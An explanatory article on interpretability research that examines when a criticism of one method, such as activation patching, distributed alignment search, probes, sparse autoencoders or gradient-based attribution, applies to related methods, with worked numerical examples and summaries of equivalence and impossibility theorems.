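# When a criticism of one interpretability method applies to related methods

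## Interpretability methods, method families and what transfer means

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network turns its input into its output. Engineers write the training procedure, but training produces the network's internal settings, often billions of numbers that nobody can read like a program. Researchers have built many methods for studying what happens inside a network, and a good number are variants of one another.

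When a paper shows that one method can produce convincing but wrong explanations, it can be hard to tell whether people who use similar methods should worry. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda argued that when researchers edit a network's internal state along a chosen direction, the output may change as hoped only because the edit activates a pathway that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) recounts the reply from the developers of one method that makes such edits, who said that this follows from how networks work and that a good method ought to find such directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) described a related fault in *Parasite Features* and had to explain how it differs from the earlier one. Anyone using a similar method has to decide which of these arguments, if any, applies to it.

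### The basic methods

Each layer of a neural network takes a list of numbers and computes a new list, which becomes the input to the next layer. The numbers a layer produces for a given input are its *activations*, and each position in the list is a *neuron*. If a layer has 768 neurons, its activations are a point in a 768-dimensional space. A *direction* in that space is a fixed weighted mixture of neurons, and the activation along it is the sum of each neuron's value times its weight. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers care about directions because a mixture of neurons may track one concept more cleanly.

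*Feature attribution* gives each pixel or word in the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. Many versions start from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. The scores show which parts of the input matter, but not how the model computes the output from them.

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations. If the probe is accurate, the activations contain information about that property.

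A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) needs no labels. It rebuilds the activations from a large set of directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Training minimises

$$\|\mathbf{a}-\psi(\phi(\mathbf{a}))\|^2+\lambda\|\phi(\mathbf{a})\|_1$$

where $\mathbf{a}$ is the activations, $\phi$ turns them into a list of strengths, one per direction, and $\psi$ rebuilds them from that list. The first term penalises a poor rebuild. The second penalises the total strength in use, which pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers then look at which inputs activate each direction and give it a name. The SAE has two close relatives: a *transcoder* predicts a layer's output from its input in the same sparse way, and a *crosscoder* learns one set of directions for several layers or several models.

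*Activation patching*, also known as an interchange intervention, changes the network's internal state, unlike the methods described so far. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some activations from one run into the other, and observes the output. Patching is the main way to test a *causal abstraction*, the claim that some simpler algorithm describes the network. For the claim to hold, changing a variable in the algorithm must have the same effect on the output as changing the matching part of the network. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* when it accurately describes the computation the network performs and is not merely plausible.

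### A patching test, step by step

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) trained a small network on a puzzle with four objects, a, b, c and d. The correct answer is True if both pairs match (a = b and c = d) or neither does. The network solved the task perfectly, but that doesn't show how it did so. One hypothesis is that it works out whether a = b, stores the result somewhere in an early layer, and uses it later to get the answer.

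To test the hypothesis, researchers take a *base* input and a *source* input and work out what the algorithm would output for the base if its stored value of "a = b" came from the source.

| | a = b | c = d | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: (A, B, C, D) | False | False | True |
| Source: (A, A, B, B) | True | True | True |
| Base, with "a = b" from the source | True | False | False |

Under the algorithm, the answer should flip to False. We then intervene on the network in the same way. We run it on both inputs, copy the activations that supposedly hold "a = b" from the source run into the other run, and let that run finish. This pair makes a good test because both inputs give True when left alone, so the output would stay True if the patched activations did nothing or if they carried over the whole source input. We expect False if they hold "a = b" and nothing else that matters here.

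*Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the fraction of input pairs for which the network's output after the intervention matches the algorithm's prediction. With only two possible answers, guessing would give an IIA of roughly 0.5.

IIA can distinguish between hypotheses that ordinary accuracy cannot. An algorithm that stores only the identity of the first object, and makes every comparison in the last step, also solves the puzzle perfectly. But its IIA never rose above 0.55 in these experiments, while the algorithm that stores "a = b" reached 0.99 and one that stores both "a = b" and "c = d" reached 1.00.

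Those high scores depended on choosing the right thing to patch. When Geiger and colleagues searched through groups of neurons for the best match to the two-variable algorithm, the best score was only 0.60. They explain why with a toy network of two neurons that computes "p and q". Its weights rotate the input point by 20 degrees, and it answers True if the two neurons then add up to more than 1.8. The neurons' values are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1). Patching p from the source into the base should give "True and True", but copying the first neuron gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers False. The hypothesis is correct, but the patch fails because each neuron holds a mixture of p and q. Rotating the activations back by 20 degrees, swapping the first coordinate, and rotating them forward again gives a sum of 1.88, so the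 network answers True.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) automates this step. It keeps the network fixed and learns a rotation of the activations so that patching in the rotated coordinates has the effect the algorithm predicts as often as possible. A rotation is one kind of *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-describes activations so that parts of them match an algorithm's variables. The 1.00 above came from DAS.

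### When a criticism transfers

A criticism of a method rests on *premises* about how the method works, such as what it computes or what it can adjust. It includes a *demonstration* that the method can mislead, which may be a proof, a constructed example or an experiment. It undermines a *claim* that people use the method to support. The criticism transfers to a related method when that method meets the premises and people use it to support the same kind of claim.

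The best-known criticism of probes is that predicting a property from a network's activations does not show that the network computes with that property. A probe counts as successful once it can predict the property, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points to work by Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can pick up properties that a network encodes without using.

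Researchers often score a written description of an SAE direction by how well it predicts when the direction is active. The same criticism applies to anyone who infers from a good score that the network uses the concept, because the score measures only prediction. It does not apply to amnesic probing, where the researcher removes the property from the activations and checks whether the behaviour changes. Nor does it apply to an ordinary probe, the method originally criticised, when the probe is used only to flag a property and its user makes no claim about what the network does with it.

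Whether a criticism transfers therefore depends partly on the kind of claim being made. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using a three-rung ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and applies it to refusal, when a model turns down a harmful request. A claim on the lowest rung is that activations predict whether the model refuses. A claim on the middle rung is that changing the activations changes how often it refuses. A claim on the top rung concerns a single case, such as that a particular change would have made the model refuse a prompt it complied with. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

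Papers do not always make clear which rung they mean. In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They blame unsettled vocabulary more than bad findings. Verbs like "encodes" can describe a correlation or a mechanism. A reader has to work out what a paper claims before judging whether a criticism applies to it.

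### Four ways to be related

People use "family" loosely for methods that share a formula, an assumption, the quantity they measure, or the test by which researchers judge them successful. A criticism of one method applies to others that share the feature its premises mention, but not necessarily to methods related in other ways.

Gradient-times-input and integrated gradients are attribution methods with a shared formula. Both multiply an input's distance from some baseline by a gradient. Gradient-times-input uses the gradient at the input itself, while integrated gradients averages it along the path from the baseline. Suppose a network's output equals its input up to 1 and then stays at 1. At input 2, with baseline 0, the gradient is zero, so gradient-times-input gives a score of 0 even though the output has risen by 1. Along the path, the gradient is 1 for half the way and 0 for the rest,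 so integrated gradients gives 2 × ½ = 1. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, calls the failure of gradient-times-input here saturation and lists path integration as the fix. A criticism about saturation therefore applies to gradient-times-input but not to integrated gradients, despite the shared formula. A criticism that the user's choice of baseline shapes the scores applies to both methods.

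Linear probes, SAEs and DAS with a rotation all assume that networks encode concepts along straight directions or flat subspaces. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) traces a large body of work on probing, erasing concepts and disentangling activations to this assumption. To see how it can fail, suppose one neuron holds a and another holds b, each as +1 or −1. Then "a = b" is true at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and false at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The activations fully determine whether a = b, but no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones, so any method that looks for "a = b" along a single direction will miss it or find only part of it. Barez and colleagues cite real counterexamples and treat the linear hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings. Evidence against the hypothesis is a problem for all the methods that rely on it.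 The criticism that probes cannot show that a network uses the information they find does not transfer to DAS, despite the shared assumption, because DAS intervenes on the activations.

Joshi and colleagues call the exact quantity a method targets its *estimand*, a term from statistics. A probe's estimand is how well one can read a property from the activations. Activation patching targets the effect that changing part of the model's internal state has on its output. Path patching and causal tracing target this effect too. Path patching swaps activations only along chosen connections, while causal tracing damages the input and restores one internal piece at a time. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that all three patching and tracing methods build on the same logic.

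A small example adapted from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shows how related methods can share a fault. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. Copying A's value from a run on input 1 into a run on input 0 flips the output, which makes A look like *the* mechanism. The same swap with B also flips it. A large effect therefore shows that a part can change the output, but not that it is the only part that can, and this limit applies to every method that reports this effect. Other faults depend on how a method is carried out. Setting A to zero in a run on input 1 leaves the output unchanged because B is still 1, so a researcher who relied on this test would miss A. Stanford AI Lab describes zeroing and swapping as the same operation with different replacement values. Here the fault comes from using zero as the replacement value, and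 the swap avoids it.

Researchers use the same test of success, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), to judge searches over neurons, learned rotations and far more flexible alignment maps. Because IIA is an average, a score of 0.9 may mean that a hypothesis fails occasionally on all sorts of inputs, or that it is perfect on four-fifths of the tests and at chance (50%) on the rest. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) presents a method for distinguishing these cases by dividing the inputs into regions where the hypothesis holds and regions where it fails. The worry about averages applies to any method scored by IIA. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm. Their proof does not extend to distributed alignment search (DAS) with a rotation, because it requires the freedom to choose any map.

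So DAS belongs to several families. It shares an assumption with linear probes, an estimand with patching and a test with flexible alignment maps, and a criticism based on one of these shared features can apply to DAS even when criticisms based on the others do not. Asking whether DAS is "like" probing is therefore of little use without specifying the criticism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes the same sort of comparison formally, defining each method by the questions it must answer about the network, the explanations it allows and its measure of error. When the questions are swaps between inputs, IIA is one minus the average error.

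### Other models, tasks and inputs

Transferring a finding from one method to another is different from transferring it to another network. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a finding about one model might hold for another. The corresponding parts may do the same job, develop at a similar point in training, sit in a similar position, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. Trott then tracked attention heads that look back at the previous word or word fragment through the training of Pythia language models of four sizes and with different random seeds. The heads developed in very consistent ways across the models, but their positions were less consistent. So even within one method and one kind of component, a finding may transfer only in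 part.

A finding can also fail when the task or inputs change. Joshi and colleagues cite circuits (small sets of components that seem to carry out a task) that proved brittle when the inputs changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that reverted when someone paraphrased the question.

If researchers show that method A misleads on a small model, anyone who applies that criticism to method B on a large model needs to argue both that it carries over to the other method and that it carries over to the larger model. One counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a high score guarantees a faithful explanation, and the refutation holds for untested models too, because a guarantee allows no exceptions. But a single constructed case doesn't show how often the failure occurs in practice.

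### Extending too far, excusing too easily

One mistake is to extend a criticism to methods that do not meet its premises. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues reported that some attribution maps still looked sensible after they had randomised the network's weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* links this failure to methods that alter the rules for passing gradients back through the network, and gives guided backpropagation as the example. The finding therefore does not show that attribution maps in general ignore the network. A method that leaves those rules alone may have other problems, but it needs its own test before anyone concludes that it has this one.

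The opposite error is to assume that a criticism does not apply to a related method because that method looks different. Researchers turned to causal methods partly because probes could not show what a network uses, but the newer methods can still share other problems with probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It collects reports from 2018 to 2025 of a similar failure, in which attribution, probes, SAEs, circuit discovery and causal abstraction produced plausible explanations of random networks. Over those years, researchers introduced remedies such as random baselines case by case.

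At each step a defender could have replied that the earlier finding concerned a different method, and would have been right about the formula and estimand. But people judged the methods in the same flawed way. They counted a good score as a discovery, often without a *null control*, a run of the method where there is nothing to find, to see what score it gives. Wrongly exempting a related method from a criticism is probably harder to catch than wrongly applying the criticism to it. An overextended criticism fails once somebody checks its premises against the method, whereas an exempted method keeps producing plausible results, which give nobody a reason to check.

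## How formal comparisons group methods into families

Writing two methods down as mathematics and comparing them is a good way to find out whether they share a premise. Researchers have done this for dozens of interpretability methods, and the links they have found differ in strength. Some methods provably return the same scores under certain conditions, some are the same formula with different settings, and some share only a vocabulary that can describe them all. Papers often call any of these results a unification, but the results support very different conclusions about whether a criticism of one method applies to another.

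If two methods return the same scores on a network, any criticism of one method's scores on that network also applies to the other's. If two methods are the same formula with different settings, a criticism of one applies to the other only when it depends on the part they share and not on a setting where they differ. A shared vocabulary helps us state a criticism's premises precisely enough to check them against another method, but it doesn't by itself show that the criticism applies.

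### Same scores, under conditions

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, compared four attribution methods: gradient-times-input, integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT. LRP divides the network's output among the neurons below in proportion to their contributions, layer by layer, until it reaches the input. DeepLIFT works similarly but divides the difference between the output and the output on a baseline input.

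Ancona and colleagues proved that LRP and DeepLIFT, despite looking like different procedures, also multiply the input, or its distance from the baseline, by a kind of gradient. The ordinary gradient uses the slope of each nonlinear function $f$ in the network, and these methods replace that slope with another quantity. Here $z$ is the value that goes into $f$ on the input being explained, and $\bar z$ is the corresponding value on the baseline.

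| Method | Quantity used at each nonlinearity |
|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | the slope, $f'(z)$ |
| ε-LRP, a common version of LRP | $f(z)/z$ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | $(f(z)-f(\bar z))/(z-\bar z)$ |

Integrated gradients keeps the true slope and averages the gradient along its path.

Many networks use the ReLU function, which returns $z$ when $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope and the ratio $f(z)/z$ are both 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so ε-LRP and gradient-times-input give identical scores in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs. If the network also has no *biases* (constants added before each nonlinearity), DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives the same scores, because every $\bar z$ is then zero.

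How well ε-LRP works depends on the network's nonlinearity. A sigmoid at $z = 0.01$ returns about 0.5, so $f(z)/z$ is about 50, while the true slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP failed to produce meaningful scores in networks built from sigmoids.

A lot can depend on a bias, even in a single neuron. Suppose $f = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2 + b)$, the input is (3, 2) and the baseline is (0, 0). When b = 0, the output is 4 and the slopes are 2 and −1, so gradient-times-input gives 3 × 2 = 6 and 2 × (−1) = −2. The slopes are constant between the baseline and the input, so integrated gradients also gives (6, −2).

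When b = −2, the output falls to 2. The slopes at (3, 2) haven't changed, so gradient-times-input still gives (6, −2). But the neuron's output and slopes are now zero along the first half of the path, so integrated gradients gives half as much, (3, −1). The table also includes *occlusion*, which sets one input at a time to zero and records how far the output drops.

| | b = 0 | b = −2 |
|---|---|---|
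| Gradient-times-input | (6, −2) | (6, −2) |
| ε-LRP | (6, −2) | (6, −2) |
| Integrated gradients | (6, −2) | (3, −1) |
| DeepLIFT | (6, −2) | (3, −1) |
| Occlusion | (4, −2) | (2, −2) |
| Change in output from baseline | 4 | 2 |

The scores from integrated gradients add up to the change in output in both columns, a property called *completeness*. The scores from gradient-times-input add up to 4 in both columns, which doesn't match the change in output when b = −2. Some criticisms rely on completeness, including the impossibility theorems that Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved for attribution. Such a criticism applies to both methods' scores when b = 0, but only to those from integrated gradients when b = −2. An equivalence between methods holds for a class of networks, so anyone who relies on it has to check that their network belongs to that class.

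They also have to check which version of a method they are using. The ε-LRP of Ancona and colleagues assigns the bias a share of the output. When b = −2, the contributions are 6 from $x_1$, −2 from $x_2$ and −2 from the bias, which total 2, so $x_1$ receives 2 × 6/2 = 6. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* leaves the bias out of the rule. The contributions then total 4, and the scores are 2 × 6/4 = 3 for $x_1$ and 2 × (−2)/4 = −1 for $x_2$. This may be why the taxonomy limits the match between ε-LRP and gradient-times-input to networks without biases, a condition that the proof by Ancona and colleagues does not need. A criticism of gradient-times-input may therefore apply to only some implementations of LRP.

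DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agree in both columns, but they may not agree in larger networks. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods' scores were usually close, except in recurrent networks that multiply activations together. According to the taxonomy, this agreement can also fail in networks with attention or skip connections, which include today's language models. A criticism of one method's scores is therefore a reason to suspect the other's and to run both methods on the network in question. The same caution applies to the approximate equivalence that Makelov, Lange and Nanda found between patching a subspace and editing a fact in a model's weights.

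Ancona and colleagues also proved that, unless the model behaves linearly, none of the five methods in the table can be right about every set of inputs that might be removed. In the neuron with b = 0, for example, removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 4, removing $x_2$ raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 4. Scores that are right about each removal alone would have to be 4 and −2, but these add up to 2 instead of 4. The methods have this limit because they give each input a single number, which can't represent interactions between inputs. Any other method that gives each input a single number has the same problem, even if its formula is completely different.

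### One formula, different settings

Many attribution methods remove part of the input and observe what changes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) classifies 26 of them by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. Occlusion, for example, sets a feature to zero and reports how much a single prediction drops. Shapley values average the effect of adding a feature over every order in which the features could be added. A permutation test shuffles one feature's values across a dataset and measures how much worse the model performs.

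These choices help show which methods a criticism applies to. Dylan Slack and colleagues trained models that discriminated on real data but looked harmless when examined with LIME or SHAP. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. Both methods query the model on inputs with features removed, though they summarise the results differently. Those inputs don't look like real data, so a model can treat them differently. The attack exploits how the methods remove features, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes using only realistic inputs as a remedy.

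Even two methods called SHAP can remove features in different ways. Suppose a model returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, and the data contain only the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. We want to explain the output of 1 at (1, 1). One version replaces an absent feature with a value drawn from the data, regardless of the other feature. It gives all the credit to $x_1$ (scores of 1 and 0). Another version infers the absent feature from the one that is present. Since $x_2 = 1$ implies that $x_1 = 1$, each feature gets half the credit (scores of 0.5 and 0.5).

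The criticism that SHAP can credit features the model ignores applies to the version that infers absent features. The criticism that SHAP queries the model on impossible inputs, such as (1, −1), applies to the version that replaces absent features independently.

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, group attribution methods in another way. They show that eight methods all approximate the network $f$ near an input $\mathbf{x}_0$ with a simple linear model $g$:

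$$g^*=\arg\min_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim\mathcal{Z}}\ \ell(f,g,\mathbf{x}_0,\xi)$$

The methods differ only in $\mathcal{Z}$, which determines how each method alters the input, and $\ell$, which measures how far $g$ is from $f$ on the altered copies.

| Method | Altered copies of the input | What $g$ has to match |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | random noise added | gradients |
| Plain gradient | as above, with the noise shrinking to zero | gradients |
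| C-LIME | random noise added | outputs |
| Integrated gradients | whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | gradients |
| Gradient-times-input | whole input scaled by a factor very close to 1 | gradients |
| LIME, KernelSHAP (a way to estimate Shapley values), occlusion | features switched off, in patterns that differ by method | outputs |

Han and colleagues proved a "no free lunch" theorem about the formula. However well $g$ fits $f$ on one set of altered inputs, there is another set on which its worst error is at least $d(f,\mathcal{G})$, the smallest worst-case error that any model of the same simple kind could achieve. For example, the linear function $2x_1 - x_2 - 2$ exactly matches the neuron with b = −2 near (3, 2), but at (0, 0) it gives −2 while the neuron outputs 0. The proof doesn't depend on the form of $\ell$, the kind of simple model or the first set of altered inputs,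 so the theorem applies to all eight methods and to any new method that fits the formula.

Other criticisms depend on a method's settings. Han and colleagues note that LIME software can overfit because it fits $g$ to a small random sample without checking it on held-out copies. This criticism does not apply to the plain gradient, which needs no sample. KernelSHAP also uses a sample in practice, but it gives exact Shapley values when it uses every possible pattern of missing features. A criticism of its sampling noise therefore does not apply to Shapley values calculated exactly.

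Six well-known methods, including DeepLIFT and guided backpropagation, fall outside the formula of Han and colleagues, but criticisms of methods inside it can still apply to them. DeepLIFT gave the same scores as integrated gradients in the single-neuron example, so any criticism of those scores applies to DeepLIFT as well. The excluded methods do not necessarily share the same faults, either. In the evidence collected in the taxonomy, guided backpropagation fails the test with randomised weights, while DeepLIFT passes it.

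### From hidden choices to failures

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, which appeared in July 2026, applies this kind of reasoning to attribution as a whole. It describes methods by five choices that users rarely see: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path from the baseline to the input, how the method alters inputs, and the rule for passing scores back through the network. It then links choices to known failures, including these:

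| Source of the problem | Failure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs that look unlike real data | Implausible explanations | Occlusion, SHAP, LIME |
| Choice of baseline | Scores that change with the baseline | Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT |
| Reliance on gradients where the output is flat | Missed features | Plain gradient, integrated gradients with few steps |
| Modified rule for passing gradients back | Scores that barely depend on the network's weights | Guided backpropagation |
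| Random sampling | Unstable scores | LIME, KernelSHAP |

Whether a method has a particular problem can depend on its settings. Software approximates integrated gradients by evaluating the gradient at a number of points along the path from the baseline to the input. If the baseline is zero and the only point used is the input itself, the calculation is identical to gradient-times-input, so it misses the same features.

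Some entries in the table are not always faults. For example, if a model multiplies its two inputs, then $f(1,1) = 1$. Integrated gradients splits the credit equally, (½, ½), from the baseline (0, 0), but gives (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0) because only $x_2$ changes along the path. Under the taxonomy, both answers are correct for their baselines. The objection applies when someone leaves the baseline unstated or presents one set of scores as *the* importance of the features.

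The table works best as a guide to what to check. It links choices to failures that researchers have reported, but it does not show how often each failure occurs or how serious it is on a particular network.

### One language for methods that act on activations

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) describe methods that look inside a network in common terms. They treat both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, in which each variable has a *mechanism* that computes its value from other variables. They can describe a method by how it changes or re-describes the network's variables and by the simpler model it compares the network to.

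The simplest intervention replaces a mechanism with a constant. Patching needs only this intervention, with constants taken from another run. Path patching repeats the operation, so the values it copies may come from a run in which an intervention was already made.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) changes one direction spread across many neurons and leaves the other information in those neurons intact. Replacing the neurons with constants would overwrite that information too, so Geiger and colleagues define an *interventional*, an operation that takes the old mechanism and returns a new one. For DAS, the new mechanism computes the activations as before and then replaces only the part in the chosen direction. *Steering*, which adds a fixed vector to the activations to change the model's behaviour, also fits this definition, because the new mechanism is the old one plus a constant.

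Geiger and colleagues treat concept erasure, which removes information about a concept from the activations, as a form of ablation (knocking out part of a network). They describe causal scrubbing, a way to test hypotheses about a network, in the same terms. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and DAS both translate activations into new variables. They model this translation as invertible. The rotation in DAS is exactly invertible, but an SAE is only approximately invertible because it doesn't rebuild the activations perfectly.

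The language even covers LIME and integrated gradients, by treating each as a comparison with a model that has only an input and an output. Two methods can both fit a language this broad without sharing a fault, but describing them in it can help us check whether they do. For example, the objection that a method puts the network into states that never occur on ordinary inputs could apply to patching, DAS and steering, because they all change the activations. It doesn't apply to an SAE that only describes activations, but it could apply once someone edits the activations along the SAE's directions.

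### Tests that disagree

In this language, a full causal abstraction requires the network and the algorithm to agree on every matched variable after every intervention. This is hard to check, so researchers use weaker tests, and three of these give conflicting results about which hypotheses are correct.

The interchange-intervention test from the previous section makes matching swaps in the network and the algorithm, then compares only the final outputs. Causal scrubbing intervenes only in the network, using swaps that would leave every value in the algorithm unchanged, so if the hypothesis is right, the network's average output should not change either. The test for *locally consistent abstractions* learns a translation from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. It then checks, one step at a time, that running the network's step and translating the result gives the same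 answer as translating first and running the algorithm's step.

| Hypothesis about the network | Interchange interventions | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part carries the whole input forward | fails | passes | fails |
| It contains an invented mechanism that never affects the output | passes | passes | fails |
| It has one mechanism, when there are really two identical copies | fails | fails | often passes |

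The first hypothesis passes causal scrubbing because the test allows no swaps. If every part carries the whole input, any swap from a different input would change a value in the algorithm. The invented mechanism passes both tests that measure only the output. It fails a test that checks each step, because no activations in the network behave as the hypothesis predicts.

For the last hypothesis, suppose the network computes the same number twice and outputs the average. The number is 0 for the base input and 1 for the source. If we copy one of the two values from the source, the algorithm predicts an output of 1, but the network gives (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. On ordinary inputs the two values are always equal, so each step looks correct when we check it separately.

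The tests also treat small errors differently. For example, a network might simulate a double pendulum with 64-bit numbers, while the hypothesis is that it uses 32-bit numbers. Each step matches almost perfectly, so the error on the local test is small. But the motion is chaotic, and over a long simulation the rounding differences grow until the outputs no longer match. The hypothesis then does very badly on the other two tests. Causal scrubbing is more lenient in one respect because it compares averages, so outputs that are too high on some inputs can cancel out outputs that are too low on others.

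These constructed cases show that a criticism of one test need not apply to another, even when both approximate the same ideal, though the tests may often agree in practice. Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing can miss invented mechanisms, while local consistency can miss a duplicate. Missing a duplicate is a flaw only if a complete explanation has to include it, and someone who only wants to know how the network gets its answers on ordinary inputs may not mind leaving it out.

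### What the evidence cannot tell apart

Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers making a claim state its estimand, *intervention class* and *equivalence class*. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that the claim is about. The equivalence class is the set of explanations that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They illustrate this with two iron filings, only one of them magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, so they are equivalent on that evidence, but a magnet can tell them apart.

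Applied to common methods, the proposal gives answers like these:

| Method | What it measures | What its evidence cannot tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | whether a straight boundary separates examples with and without a concept | a model that uses the concept and one that merely carries information about it |
| Activation patching | how replacing an activation changes the output | different mechanisms that respond to the patch in the same way |
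| SAE | a sparse set of directions that rebuilds the activations | other sets of directions that score equally well |
| DAS | how closely swaps in a subspace match an algorithm's predictions | different choices of axes within that subspace |

SAEs and DAS both learn new directions in which to describe activations. But the criticism that good reconstruction does not show what a model uses applies to SAEs and not to DAS, because DAS is not scored on reconstruction.

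Two methods can measure different things even when their calculations are nearly the same. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose total value in ten years is $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Gradient-times-input, which differs only in multiplying each gradient by the amount invested, gives \$105,000 and \$10,000, so most of the total comes from the first. Both rankings are correct, even though they are opposite. The criticism that the plain gradient fails to show where the total came from therefore does not apply to gradient-times-input.

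A method's equivalence class, the set of solutions that satisfy its training objective equally well, can matter even more than how the method is built. An autoencoder trained only to rebuild its input could do so equally well by storing speech and music separately or by storing their sum and difference. Training an SAE to produce sparse descriptions rules out some of these mixtures but does not guarantee a unique answer. Joshi and colleagues contrast this with *sparse shift autoencoders*, which train on pairs of inputs that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the pairs vary enough, a theorem guarantees that the autoencoder recovers the concepts that changed, though not their order or scale. It cannot separate speech from music if the two always change together.

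Ordinary SAEs can be criticized because equally good solutions may pick out different directions. This criticism doesn't apply to sparse shift autoencoders when the theorem's conditions hold. The criticism that the model may not use these directions still applies to both methods, because the theorem covers only what the activations contain.

Joshi and colleagues put sparse shift autoencoders in the same family as DAS because both come with a theory of what they can recover. But DAS tests its directions by intervening on the network, whereas a sparse shift autoencoder learns only from observed activations. The criticism that a method hasn't shown the network uses the directions it finds therefore applies to the autoencoder but not to DAS, and anyone who judged the family as a whole would be wrong about one of them.

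## Impossibility theorems for feature attribution

When a criticism is a theorem, we can tell whether it applies to a related method by checking the theorem's conditions one at a time. How widely the criticism applies depends on what those conditions describe. One well-known theorem about attribution covers every method whose scores obey two algebraic rules, regardless of how the method computes them. Another covers one procedure for passing scores back through a network, and a small change to that procedure can make the theorem inapplicable.

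### Completeness and linearity

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that attribution methods with two popular properties can do no better than guessing at some questions about a model. One property is completeness, which the previous section introduced. If $\phi_j(f,x)$ is the score of feature $j$ for model $f$ on input $x$, and $x'$ is the baseline, then

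$$\sum_j \phi_j(f,x) = f(x)-f(x')$$

Methods that use many baselines replace $f(x')$ with the average output over them. The other property is linearity. If we build a model by adding two models together, its scores are the sums of theirs:

$$\phi(\alpha f+\beta g,\,x)=\alpha\,\phi(f,x)+\beta\,\phi(g,x)$$

Both sound harmless, and people who design attribution methods usually present them as virtues.

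Three models, each with a single feature $x$, illustrate the problem. Model A returns $x$. Model B rises to 1.5 at $x = 0.5$, then falls with a slope of −1. Model C rises to 1 at $x = 0.5$, then stays flat. A network with two ReLUs can compute any of them. We want to explain each model's output at $x = 1$, with a baseline of 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Score from any complete method | Output at 1.1 |
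|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With only one feature, completeness requires a score of 1 for all three models, even though slightly increasing the feature raises A's output, lowers B's and doesn't change C's.

Linearity extends the problem to models with many features. Without it, a method's scores could add up to the right total and still reveal the slope through how that total is split among the features. Suppose we add some function of a second feature to A, B or C. Integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP give a feature zero credit for a function that doesn't depend on it, so by linearity the first feature still scores 1 and the second feature's score depends only on its own function. The scores therefore don't reveal the slope, even when considered together.

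Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test, in which someone uses the scores to answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. They add the lowest chance of answering correctly when the answer is "yes" to the lowest chance when it is "no". Tossing a coin gives a total of 1. They prove that no rule based on the scores of a complete and linear method can do better. In the example, a rule that answers "yes" with probability $p$ for a score of 1 is right about A with probability $p$ and right about B with probability $1-p$, which again total 1.

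The theorem applies to several uses of attribution, including describing how a model behaves near an input, finding spurious features it relies on, and *algorithmic recourse* (telling someone what to change to get a different decision). For example, a rejected loan applicant whose income has a positive SHAP score can't conclude from the score that earning more would help.

### What the conditions leave out

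The theorem holds only if the class of models is rich enough to contain shapes like B and C. Neural networks easily meet this condition. If we knew instead that the model was a straight line through the origin, we could infer from a score of 1 that its slope was 1. The baseline must also be some distance from the region we are asking about. With a baseline of 0.9 instead of 0, the scores would be 0.1 for A, −0.1 for B and 0 for C, which gives the right answer each time.

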